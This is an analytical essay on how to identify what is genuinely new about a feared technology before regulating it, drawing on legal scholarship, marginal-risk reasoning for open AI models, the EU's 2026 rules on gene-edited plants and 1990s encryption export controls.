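# Finding what is actually new about a feared technology before regulating it

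## What it means for a technology to be new, and how to test it

When a new technology alarms people, lawmakers often respond with a rule aimed at it, such as a ban, a licence, an export control or a duty to test. Governments have done this for genetically engineered crops, encryption software, laboratory work on dangerous viruses and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Every such rule must be based on some feature of the technology. A rule on crops can be based on the laboratory method used to make a plant or on the plant's traits, and a rule on AI can be based on the amount of computing used to build a system or on what the system can do. A new technology shares most of its features with older tools that people already live with, and often only one or two features account for any added danger. A rule based on the wrong feature burdens harmless uses without reducing the danger.

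To find the right feature, researchers compare the technology with what people could already do, look for the hardest step in causing a harm, check whether a new product differs in any way that matters from an accepted one, or set numerical thresholds above which a rule applies. These methods all depend on some idea of what makes a technology new, which lawyers have argued about since the 1990s.

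### Choosing before the evidence is in

Lawmakers usually have to decide how to regulate a technology when they know least about it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1981). Early in a technology's life nobody can predict its social consequences, and by the time the bad ones appear, it is so embedded in the economy that controlling it is extremely difficult. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) gives examples of lawmaking that came too early and too late. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some commentators on international law expected technology that could change the weather and proposed whole new legal regimes for it, but the technology never came. Governments set few security rules for internet-connected appliances and voting machines at the start, and now households and states do not want to pay to overhaul the vulnerable devices.

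A lawmaker can also act at the right time but regulate the wrong feature of a technology. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to get copyright owners paid for digital copying. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) explains that this then meant copying onto digital tape. The drafters excluded recordings on a computer's hard drive because hardly anyone listened to music on a computer. The Act therefore didn't cover MP3 players, which copy music from a hard drive, and in less than six years it had lost its practical effect. Copyright owners were worried about cheap copying by ordinary listeners, but Congress had regulated a kind of recorder.

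### Degree and kind

Most new things differ from old ones only in degree, by being faster, cheaper or more convenient. The electric can opener, an example from Bennett Moses, saves time and requires no change to any law. In vitro fertilisation, however, allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child, so a custody rule that referred to "the mother" no longer identified one person. A companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007), warns against seeing such problems everywhere. Traffic rules apply easily to cars with electric windows, and a Massachusetts court had little difficulty accepting a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

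A technology that differs from earlier ones only in degree can still warrant a lawmaker's concern. American gun law is an example. As Crootof and Ard describe it, federal law requires a license to make or sell firearms commercially but not to make a gun for oneself. That was reasonable while making a working gun at home took money and skill and buying one was easier. Home manufacture was always possible, and a 3D printer and a downloaded file only make it easier, but Congress wrote the law when the difficulty kept the number of homemade guns small.

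Kaminski's *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (2021) gives a general account of such cases. It uses the constitutional scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel's idea of an "imagined regulatory scene", the typical situation that people have in mind when they write or interpret a rule, and against which the rule makes sense. Part of that background is physical. Before about 1890 Americans had no specific right to sue over a published private photograph, and hardly needed one. Drawing a neighbour from memory took time and skill, newspapers had no market in such pictures, and a town could shame its gossips. After easy-to-use cameras and scandal sheets arrived, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that only a new legal right would restore the protection that circumstances had supplied. The legal scholar Harry Surden, whose work Kaminski discusses, calls these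 circumstances latent structural constraints. They include the expense or labour once involved in sequencing DNA, copying a book by hand, or searching paper court files for one person's name.

A feature of a technology is *qualitatively new* when it removes a constraint that existing rules or defences relied on, rather than only making a known activity somewhat easier. To apply this definition, an analyst has to name the constraint and the rule or defence that relied on it, then show that the constraint is gone.

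Barbed wire, another of the cases in Bennett Moses, easily passes the test. Some American states wanted to keep land open for cattle drovers, so they let a farmer recover for damage by straying cattle only if the farmer had put up a proper fence. The statutes kept the range open because fencing a large tract was expensive. Barbed wire made it cheap, and the same statutes no longer had that effect. Fences already existed, but the statutes had depended on their high price.

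The word "somewhat" makes the definition hard to apply. Surden's phrasing helps, since it refers to constraints that made an activity so costly that it was "effectively impossible" on a widespread basis. The test is therefore whether the act becomes common enough that people can no longer rely on its being rare, not how far the cost falls. If an activity was a hundred times too expensive for ordinary people, a tenfold fall in cost may change nothing, but a small fall can make a rare act common if the activity was only just too expensive.

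Kaminski records two objections to this kind of reasoning. One is that it is conservative, because it treats the balance before the technology as the correct one. That is a fair objection to anyone who argues that the law must restore a constraint because it has gone, but the definition does not require that conclusion. A California statute of 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child, unless he was impotent. Its drafters had few other obvious ways to rule a husband out. Once blood tests removed that constraint, it made sense to change the rule built on it, and in 1980 the state did so by admitting the tests.

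The other objection is that an earlier technology may already have removed the constraint, in which case it is odd to single out the latest one. This is a useful check. Drones with cameras can see over fences, but so could helicopters and aeroplanes, so the view from above is not new. Kaminski points to two other features. The operator is far from the person in the picture, who can no longer shame the photographer into stopping, and drones are cheap enough to make constant aerial photography of everyone a real possibility. That surveillance differs in kind from older aerial photography, in Kaminski's phrase, "by being different in degree". A lawmaker who based a rule on flight alone would miss both of these features.

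### Is novelty the right question?

Some people doubt that lawmakers should look for new features at all. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the subject was "the law of the horse", a collection of questions from unrelated fields that happened to involve the same object. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) was the reply that set the terms of the later debate. Calo argues that a technology has "essential qualities", which distinguish it from earlier technology and from its own components, and that these give rise to its legal problems. For the internet they were cheap connection regardless of distance, shared digital spaces, and finer means of observing and steering users. For robots they are software's capacity to do physical harm, behaviour that nobody can fully anticipate, and people's habit of treating the machine as a social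 being. Calo calls a technology exceptional when bringing it into society requires systematic changes to law and legal institutions, and expects robotics to qualify.

A lawmaker who follows Calo therefore starts by listing the machine's distinguishing qualities, then works out which legal doctrines each one strains. If the strain is widespread, the lawmaker considers new statutes or even a new agency. Unpredictable behaviour, for instance, strains negligence law, which depends on what a defendant could have foreseen. Calo does not require the qualities to be unprecedented. Cheap communication over the internet was a "largely quantitative" change, since people could already converse across borders by post and telephone, but the courts still had to rethink when a business in one state must answer a lawsuit in another.

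Balkin, the constitutional scholar whose phrase Kaminski borrowed, objected within months. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) argues that the qualities that look essential are the ones people happen to notice at the time. Thirty years earlier, an observer might have said that the essence of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 the internet's essence might have seemed to be anonymous messages that ignored borders, but by 1999 it was clear that states could control much of the traffic and that users were less anonymous than people had supposed. Balkin also uses one of Calo's own examples against him. Lawyers care that robots can injure people physically partly because American judges and Congress had already limited liability for purely economic and informational harms online. Physical harm would stand out less against a different legal background.

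Crootof and Ard go further and drop the search for exceptional technologies. They argue that it is more useful to ask which of three familiar kinds of legal uncertainty has arisen. *Application* uncertainty is doubt about whether or how an existing rule covers the new technology. *Normative* uncertainty is doubt about whether the rule, applied that way, still achieves its purpose. *Institutional* uncertainty is doubt about who has the authority and competence to decide. Their example is a driverless car on a motorway. It is unclear whether a speed limit for human drivers applies to the car, and whether it should. If the limit exists because people react slowly, perhaps it should not; if it exists to save fuel, it should. It is also unclear whether the decision should fall to a court, which can stretch the old rule but cannot write a general new one, a legislature without technical staff,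 or a road-safety agency that knows little about robotics.

The distinctions matter because a defensible answer at one level can be a bad one at the next. Crootof and Ard cite a group of experts who considered whether the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilian objects, protects civilian data. The experts reasoned that objects are visible and tangible, and that data is neither. On that reading, an army may erase the records of a bank branch's customers even though it may not destroy the branch itself.

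A lawmaker who follows Crootof and Ard starts with existing law and classifies the uncertainty. The lawmaker then decides how much caution to adopt in the meantime, a choice that Crootof and Ard think people mostly make without noticing. A permissive stance, with no new rule until somebody shows serious harm, puts the burden of seeking change on the people the technology may hurt, who may be scattered and find it hard to organise. A precautionary stance shifts the burden towards those who stand to profit. The last step is to choose whether to stretch an old rule by analogy, write a new one or rethink the whole regime.

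A third camp would mostly leave the law alone. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, counts more than 150 federal bills on AI in a single US Congress and sees them as part of a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that goes back to the printing press. Dickinson argues that the general law of contract, injury, fraud and crime can already handle most new technology. On this view, legislators who pass special statutes early are guessing at answers "before the questions have even stabilized", and agencies then find the statutes hard to update. An essay on the site of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, places all these positions on a spectrum from writing new laws for every technology to stretching general laws to cover everything, with Calo somewhere between.

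The Audio Home Recording Act is good evidence for Dickinson's view. Printed guns are a harder case, because general criminal law punishes a shooting with a homemade weapon like any other but does not replace the licensing and tracing that federal law attaches to commercial manufacture and sale. When a rule acts before any harm occurs, by controlling a step that people used to have to take, punishing the harm afterwards is not a full substitute.

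Crootof and Ard's order of questions seems better, because it makes a lawmaker find out what has stopped working before proposing a remedy. Their second question, whether a rule still serves its purpose, is close to asking whether a constraint the rule relied on has gone. But a lawmaker who concludes that a new rule is needed must still write down what it covers, and so must ask a narrower version of Calo's question, about which feature did the damage. Neither approach shows how much damage the feature did, which has to be measured.

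### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a technology adds beyond the *baseline*, which is what people could already do with existing tools. For a single kind of deliberate harm, a simple model will do:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

marginal risk = risk with the tool − risk without it

Suppose a company faces a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody will try a particular payment fraud, which would cost it $20 million if it succeeded. The fraudster has to learn how the company approves payments, which half of them manage, and then persuade an employee to approve a false one, which a tenth of those who get that far manage. Each attempt therefore has a 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, chance of success. Now suppose there are two tools, each of which tempts a few more people to try and raises the yearly chance of an attempt to 12 per cent. Tool A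 makes the research step certain to succeed and Tool B does the same for the persuasion step, but neither changes the other step.

| | Chance of attempt | Chance of success | Yearly risk | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10% | 5% | $100,000 | – |
| Tool A (research) | 12% | 10% | $240,000 | $140,000 |
| Tool B (persuasion) | 12% | 50% | $1,200,000 | $1,100,000 |

Tool A adds $140,000 to the risk. Counting every fraud committed with it would give $240,000, but $100,000 of that was there already. Asking what would have happened without the tool is called *counterfactual comparison*, and the rise in the success rate, from 5 to 10 per cent for tool A, is its *uplift*. The two tools differ because only tool B helps with the *bottleneck*, the hardest step in the chain, which here is persuasion. Tool A may look more alarming in a demonstration, since it answers every question about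 the company's procedures perfectly, but it doesn't help with persuasion, and the difficulty of that step had protected the company.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If a rival product already on sale gives fraudsters a 9 per cent chance of success and attracts as many of them as tool A, the existing risk is $216,000 and tool A adds only $24,000, even though tool A itself has not changed. An analyst who always compares a product with last year's products will therefore find a small added risk each year while the total risk climbs. This objection applies most strongly to the safety frameworks of AI companies.

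For common harms, the risk calculation should use the expected number of attempts rather than the chance of an attempt, because cheap tools often add risk mainly by increasing that number. A large marginal risk also does not prove that a technology has a qualitatively new feature. A tool that made an ordinary crime slightly easier for millions of people could add a great deal of harm while every existing defence still worked as before. More policing might be the answer in that case, but more of the same defence will not help much when a tool removes something the defence depended on.

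### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

In practice the analyst doesn't have the numbers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for reasoning about marginal risk without them. It examines how much open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. The procedure adapts threat modelling from computer security, and little of it is specific to AI.

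The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying the misuse, the method and the attacker, since a lone hacker and a government have different resources. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. The second step is to describe the existing risk, which here is phishing done without AI. The third is to describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.

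In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk. The new tool may only duplicate an existing risk, as when a chatbot repeats biology that is on Wikipedia. Or an existing defence may already handle the risk, as when an email filter catches a phishing message whether a person or a program wrote it. The worrying cases are those where the tool makes possible something older tools did not, or produces more material than a defence such as police investigation can handle. The analyst can use more than one baseline, and might compare a downloadable model with web search or with the same model behind a company's website. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the company's safeguards work.

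The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with the new tool itself. Language models, for instance, can improve the programs engineers use to find bugs in their own software. The sixth is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as forecasts of how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show an increased risk. They suggest that researchers disagreed about open models partly because they analysed different steps under different assumptions. In February 2024, they reached preliminary findings of low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and considerable risk for faked intimate images of real people. AI has advanced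 a lot since then, so a current assessment would require running the steps again.

The paper also lists some limits of the procedure. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether to release a model. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of, which is a serious gap for a new technology. It can show that several parties, such as model developers and social media platforms, would have to act together, but it cannot make them do so.

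### Proxies, thresholds and badly aimed rules

Even a lawmaker who knows which feature of a technology is dangerous may struggle to write a usable rule against exactly that feature. Bennett Moses illustrates the problem with car brakes. "All vehicles must have ABS brakes" favours one design over others that may stop a car just as well. "All vehicles must stop within so many metres on a wet road" allows other designs, but it would still prohibit an imaginary car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Each rule closer to the real goal fixes one such problem, but the last, "all must act so as to preserve human life", is too general for a car maker to use in designing anything.

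Lawmakers normally settle for a *proxy*, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what they care about. A fairground ride might have a minimum height of 120 centimetres because the operator can measure a child's height in a second but cannot easily measure whether the safety bar will hold the child. That minimum is a *threshold*, a value at which a rule starts to apply. The rule is *overinclusive* when it turns away a sturdy child of 119 centimetres whom the bar would have held, and *underinclusive* when it admits a very thin child of 125 centimetres who could slip out.

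Nearly every rule has some of both faults, and drafters often accept them knowingly for the sake of clarity, speed or compromise. By contrast, Bennett Moses points out, nobody chooses the faults that come with new technology. They arise when circumstances change and the rule still relies on the old proxy. Under an American statute on stored communications, the police needed a warrant to read unread email that had been on a server for up to 180 days, but only an administrative subpoena, which is easier to get, for anything older. Crootof and Ard note that this line may have made sense when people routinely downloaded their mail and deleted it from the server. Once storage became cheap and people left everything there, the rule let the police read years of private correspondence without a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the government needed a warrant regardless of the email's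 age.

People also exploit a proxy's flaws deliberately. An overinclusive rule costs honest users money and lets officials choose whom to pursue. An underinclusive rule leaves a gap that everybody can see, which leads to what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovation", engineering that obeys the text of a rule but defeats its purpose. One example in Crootof and Ard is Aereo, which devised an entirely new broadcasting system to exploit what it took to be a loophole in copyright law and ended up before the US Supreme Court in 2014.

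## Genetically engineered crops: regulating the method or the plant

Until the 1970s, plant breeders could combine genes only from plants that would cross with one another. To get traits that no available plant had, they exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which change DNA in random places, and grew thousands of plants, hoping to find a useful one. Recombinant DNA, the technique of cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, made it possible in principle to give a bacterium or a crop a gene from any living thing.

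Governments had to decide whether to regulate the use of genetic engineering or the organisms it produced. The United States mostly regulated the organisms. The European Union regulated the use of the technique, and partly reversed that choice in June 2026.

### The pause of 1974 and the rules that followed

The first alarm was about laboratory bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the work. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that would join DNA from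 animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. They did not know whether the altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, whether foreign genes would work in them, or whether the genes would pass to other microbes. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions matched to a rough guess at the danger, such as sealed cabinets and weakened strains of bacteria that could not live in the wild. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines for its grant holders. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, much like those laboratories now use for dangerous pathogens, and prohibited some experiments,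 including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

The NIH's 1976 guidelines applied to a method, which was hard to avoid because nobody knew which of its products would be dangerous. Researchers then set out to learn which ones were. In 1979 Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH reported giving mice bacteria that carried the whole DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. The mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. The recombinant bacteria were much less infectious than the natural virus, which was a good baseline because laboratories already handled it. The NIH loosened its guidelines many times in the decade after it issued them.

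### Two triggers

By 1984 companies wanted to move engineered organisms from the laboratory to the field, and the White House formed a working group to decide whether existing law was sufficient. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published the result in 1986 as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. The group concluded that existing health and safety laws were mostly adequate, though some microbes needed extra requirements. Those laws already applied to uses, such as food, drugs or pesticides, so an engineered food would go to the agency that handled other foods. The group also regarded the new methods as an extension of older ones that could make "similar or identical products". Lawyers call such rules *product-based* because they depend on a thing's properties or use, whereas *process-based* rules depend on how it was made.

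In a short statement in 1987, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, found no evidence of unique hazards in either recombinant DNA techniques or the movement of genes between unrelated organisms. It said the risks were the same in kind as those of organisms altered in other ways, so regulators should judge the organism and the place where it would be released.

Growers gave up the Lenape potato, a conventionally bred variety of the 1960s, because it contained too much of the poisons that potatoes naturally make. In 1996 researchers reported that a soybean engineered with a Brazil-nut gene carried a major nut allergen, and its developer dropped it. In both cases a test of the food found the danger, and the same test would have worked whatever method the breeder had used. But the potato had reached growers before anyone ran the test, so the Academy's argument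 that the two methods carry the same kinds of risk does not show that the checks on conventional breeding are good enough.

American practice also departed from the policy. To get legal power over engineered crops, the Department of Agriculture used its law on plant pests. It required a permit for moving or releasing a "regulated article", meaning certain genetically engineered organisms that contained DNA from a plant pest. This covered most early engineered crops, because engineers usually carried genes into plants with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours on them. Pest DNA was a poor proxy for being a pest, since a scrap of it does not make a maize plant one. In 2011 the department confirmed that its rules did not cover a Kentucky bluegrass that the lawn-care company Scotts had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun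 and used no pest DNA. This resembles Burk's perverse innovation, and it put a wind-pollinated grass with wild relatives outside the permit system.

In Europe, whether a crop needed authorisation depended on the method used to produce it. Directive 2001/18 defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as an organism with changes to its genetic material that mating and the natural reshuffling of genes would not produce. Anyone who wanted to grow or sell one needed a risk assessment and an authorisation, and had to label and trace the product. FSANZ (2025), the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, calls this approach "entirely process-based", which is slightly too strong because European assessors did examine the plant itself once they had an application. According to the recent review *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*, the insect-resistant maize MON810 is still the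 only engineered crop that farmers may grow in the EU.

The directive exempted mutagenesis, the radiation and chemical treatments that breeders had used for decades. CRISPR, a later tool, guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut leaves a small change. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that CRISPR was not exempt, because the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* reports that in 2023 the Court ruled that random mutagenesis of plant cells in a dish was exempt, because breeders had long used it and it had a good safety record.

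Under these rulings, a breeder who irradiated seeds and kept a plant with dozens of unexamined changes needed no GMO authorisation, while one who used CRISPR to change a single DNA letter in a well-understood gene needed the full procedure. Inspectors also could not reliably enforce the distinction. Europe's network of official GMO laboratories stressed in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish an edited product from an ordinarily bred one if their DNA is identical.

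### A counterfactual test written as arithmetic

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed a solution in July 2023. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the final text, the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

The regulation covers plants made by *targeted mutagenesis*, which changes DNA at chosen places, or by *cisgenesis*, which inserts DNA from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. Such plants can include distant relatives that cross only with laboratory help, such as rescuing an embryo that would otherwise die. Plants that carry genes from outside this gene pool stay under the 2001 directive. The plants that the regulation covers fall into two categories. Those that "could also occur naturally or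 be produced by conventional breeding" are in category 1 and are exempt from GMO law. The rest are in category 2 and remain under GMO law with some adjustments.

This legal test is a counterfactual comparison, since it depends on whether the plant could have existed without the technique. Officials cannot repeat a century of breeding to find out, so the lawmakers instead set limits on the type, size and number of changes. The limits count nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.

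| Change to the plant's DNA | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Replacing or inserting letters by targeted mutagenesis | 20 letters per change |
| Deleting letters | No limit on length |
| Number of these changes in one protein-coding sequence | 3, leaving out changes in introns and regulatory sequences |
| Inserting DNA from the breeding gene pool, or swapping it for the plant's own | No limit on length, if the DNA is one continuous sequence |
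| Reversing or moving a stretch of the plant's own DNA | No limit on length, if the stretch is continuous |
| All changes together | 20 per monoploid genome |

Introns are stretches inside a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein, and regulatory sequences control when a gene is active. The insertions, swaps and moves in the fourth and fifth rows must also either leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted or produce a combination of sequences that already occurs in the gene pool. The lawmakers wanted to exclude plants with rearranged genes because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that these can carry new hazards.

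The limit is 20 changes per monoploid genome, which is one basic set of chromosomes. Maize has two sets in each cell and bread wheat has six, so maize is allowed 40 changes and wheat 120. The 2023 draft had allowed 20 for any plant. When Spain and the farm lobby Copa-Cogeca asked for the limit to be multiplied in this way, the French campaigning site Inf'OGM pointed out the effect.

The draft's numbers came from the European Commission's *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023), a review of 90 studies of mutation and breeding. Plants that survived treatment with radiation or chemicals typically carried between 30 and 100 genetic changes. One set of rice lines bombarded with neutrons averaged 59. Deletions were sometimes hundreds of thousands of DNA letters long, so the officials set no limit on their length. Random insertions were usually shorter than ten letters and occasionally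 reached about fifty, and the officials set the limit at twenty. They set the total number of changes allowed below the observed range because breeders are unlikely to obtain many specific changes in one plant, even when random ones are plentiful.

### Some wheat plants put through the test

Baking or toasting bread turns asparagine in the wheat flour into acrylamide, a probable carcinogen. Bread wheat has three versions of a gene that makes much of the asparagine in its grain, and two copies of each, so a breeder must disable six copies to shut the gene down. Suppose the breeder uses CRISPR to delete a few DNA letters from each copy. That makes six changes, one in each coding sequence, against a limit of 120. Once the breeder has crossed out the CRISPR genes, the plant contains no foreign DNA and belongs in category 1. It also fits the counterfactual, because a patient breeder could search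 a large collection of chemically mutated wheat for a fault in each version of the gene and then cross the three plants.

A wheat plant with far fewer altered DNA letters can fail the test. If a breeder redesigns an enzyme by making four one-letter changes spread along its coding sequence, the plant exceeds the limit of three changes in that sequence. It then falls into category 2, and its developer must apply for authorisation. Deleting the entire gene would have counted as a single change.

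Low-gluten wheat is a harder case. Researchers in Córdoba used CRISPR to disable up to 35 of the 45 genes for gliadins, the gluten proteins that do most harm to people with coeliac disease, and cut the reaction to them by 85 per cent. The review *From gluten to therapeutics* reports that groups using traditional mutagenesis and selection had all failed to breed a wheat safe for these patients. In its 2023 paper, the European Commission gave this wheat as an example of what conventional breeding had not achieved, and the draft limit of 20 would have kept it out of category 1.

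Low-gluten wheat appears to fall within the final limit of 120 changes, since its 35 edited genes, counted in both copies, come to 70. Officials had used this wheat to show what breeders cannot do, yet it will count as equivalent to a bred plant unless one of the insertions is too long or the editing caused many changes elsewhere. No authority has ruled on it, and the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed rules on proving equivalence for early 2028. The wheat may well be harmless and useful, and The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists it among the products already available or far advanced outside the EU. But multiplying the limit has made it a weaker test of whether breeders could produce the same plant.

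### Criticism from both sides

The French food and environmental safety agency, ANSES (2024), criticized the draft soon after its publication. It found several terms vague, including the "target site" where an edit happens. It also found the thresholds unjustified, because the Commission had not considered how likely conventional methods were to produce a given change or combination of changes. Most seriously, the criteria were unrelated to risk. Changing one DNA letter can disable a gene or alter what a protein does, while a long insertion may have no effect, so the risk is not proportional to the number or length of the changes. The agency wanted the test to take account of the plant's characteristics and possible risks.

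The European Parliament asked EFSA for a reply. In *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024) agreed that "target site" needed a definition and that the size of a change does not predict its effect, which they said is just as true of mutations in conventionally bred plants. The criteria were meant to sort plants into equivalent and not equivalent rather than to measure danger. The panel had found no additional hazards in the new techniques compared with conventional breeding, which includes irradiating seeds. It called the limit of 20 conservative and said it was a decision for policymakers. A maize seedling has about 20 to 30 spontaneous mutations that its parents lacked, and random mutagenesis increases that number at least a thousandfold.

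In terms of marginal risk, EFSA's argument is that a change made with CRISPR adds no risk if society already accepts the same change from a conventional breeder without assessment. I find this convincing for a plant like the low-asparagine wheat, but it depends on accepting that baseline. ANSES's *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023) points out that the proposal extends a choice made in 2001, when lawmakers required no proof of safety for conventionally bred plants.

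EFSA's figures are less convincing on whether breeding could have produced the plant. Mundorf, Simon and Engelhard (2025), in *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants*, compare the argument to a lottery. Some numbers come up every week, but that is little guide to the chance that yours will. Every maize seedling has a couple of dozen new mutations somewhere, but at the upper mutation rate that EFSA cites, a change at one particular DNA letter will turn up in only about one seedling in a hundred million, and changes at two particular letters in roughly one in ten thousand trillion. Breeders improve on these odds by finding the changes separately and crossing the plants, but crossing works badly when the genes sit close together on a chromosome or exist in dozens of copies, as the gliadin genes do.

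Mundorf and colleagues at Germany's federal nature conservation agency also found a loophole in the draft. It had no rule on spacing, so an engineer could make 20 insertions of 20 letters almost side by side, adding 400 chosen letters to a gene and in effect designing a new protein. The final text mostly closes this loophole for coding sequences by allowing only three such insertions, which add at most 20 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein. But the limit of three does not apply to regulatory sequences, where small changes can strongly affect how active a gene is.

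Other plant scientists think the limits are far too strict. Schulman, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *Proposed EU NGT legislation in light of plant genetic variation*, note that nearly all of the Commission's 90 studies predate the sequencing methods that can detect large changes reliably. In a 2024 comparison of related lentil lines, researchers counted almost 735,000 insertions and deletions, nearly 16,000 of them longer than 20 letters. Schulman and colleagues also reject the Commission's other reason for the 20-letter limit, that a random sequence of about that length is unique in a crop's genome. Plant DNA is so repetitive that in rice a sequence needs roughly 400 letters to be unique, and they would raise the limit to at least that length.

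These critics are right that nature has no sharp line at 20. But the lentil figures are for differences that built up between plants over many generations, and the existence of long insertions somewhere does not mean that a breeder could put a chosen one in a chosen place. Both groups of critics are asking what breeding can produce, but a single number cannot represent both the total amount of variation, which one group looks at, and the odds of a particular result, which the other does.

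### When a new method is a reason to look

The best argument for a process trigger is that regulators may not know which properties to check. A product-based rule needs a list of them, and a new method may produce one that nobody has thought to include. Regulating by method requires no such list, and the developer always knows which method was used, even if an inspector cannot detect it afterwards. The scientists at Asilomar faced the same uncertainty, and they chose a precaution that they could relax as evidence arrived.

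Koller (2025), in *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding*, argues that gene editing still deserves this treatment because it changes DNA in ways that older methods do not. Cells often repair radiation damage perfectly, but when a cell restores a site cut by CRISPR, the enzyme cuts it again until a faulty repair leaves a change. Natural mutations are rarer in active and essential genes, which the cell's repair machinery seems to protect. CRISPR can alter these genes and separate neighbouring genes that plants almost always inherit together. Researchers have also occasionally seen it shatter and rearrange a chromosome in plants.

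This shows that editing can reach combinations that breeders cannot. That would be a qualitatively new feature if some rule or defence relied on those combinations being out of reach. Arguably one did, because the habit of not assessing conventional varieties developed when breeders changed plants slowly and depended on chance and crossing. Koller's evidence does not show that the new combinations are dangerous, but it makes a fair case for an early, inexpensive look at the edited plant. Koller proposes something close to this, which is to describe the molecular changes first and then decide what further data to ask for.

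The 2001 directive treated the age of a method as evidence of its safety, so a technique invented after 2001 stayed inside the rules however much scientists learned about it. The 2026 regulation still covers plants because of the method used to make them, but it lets those that meet set criteria, called category 1 plants, leave most of the rules. Before an edited plant's first field trial or sale, its developer must ask the authorities to verify that it meets the criteria, which they do without a risk assessment. Some requirements still apply to category 1 plants because of how they were made. Their seed must carry a label, their names go into a public database, and organic farmers may not use them.

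### Traits that fail whatever the DNA shows

The regulation also puts plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance in category 2, even if they meet every numerical limit. The low-asparagine wheat would lose its category 1 status if its breeder also changed one letter in another gene to make it tolerate a herbicide, even though breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant wheat of this kind by chemical mutagenesis.

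The lawmakers' reasons concern the crops' effects in the field. Farmers grow herbicide-tolerant crops so that they can spray them. If they rely on one chemical year after year, resistant weeds survive and spread, and farmers then spray more. This happened with glyphosate in the United States after farmers adopted tolerant soybeans and cotton in the late 1990s. The EU also wants to cut its use of pesticides by 2030. Insecticidal plants may also harm bees and other useful insects. Comparing the plant's DNA with that of a bred plant cannot detect either problem, since a tolerant crop encourages the same spraying whether it was made with CRISPR or by treating seeds with a mutation-causing chemical.

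This is a sensible exception to an equivalence test, because the test assumes that the conventional plant is an acceptable baseline, and for these traits the lawmakers doubted it. However, the exclusion applies only to edited plants, even though the lawmakers acknowledged that the harm from herbicide tolerance arises "regardless of the breeding technique". European farmers already grow tolerant sunflowers and oilseed rape from conventional mutagenesis, which need no GMO authorisation. The French farmers' union behind the 2018 court case had been trying to stop such varieties. A rule meant to limit spraying would have to cover the tolerant crop and its herbicide together, however the crop was bred.

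## Encryption export controls: key length as the test

Like the European rules on edited plants, which count changes to DNA, American rules on exporting encryption software in the 1990s relied on a count, the number of binary digits in a secret key. Officials could easily check key length, which measures how hard a message is to read without permission. But they could not determine from it which exports would harm American intelligence, and any given length offered less protection each year as computers got cheaper.

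### Keys and bits

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a secret value called the key. Anyone with the right key can unscramble the message, and everyone else has to guess the key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to the combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another. Cryptographers call trying keys in this way a brute-force search.

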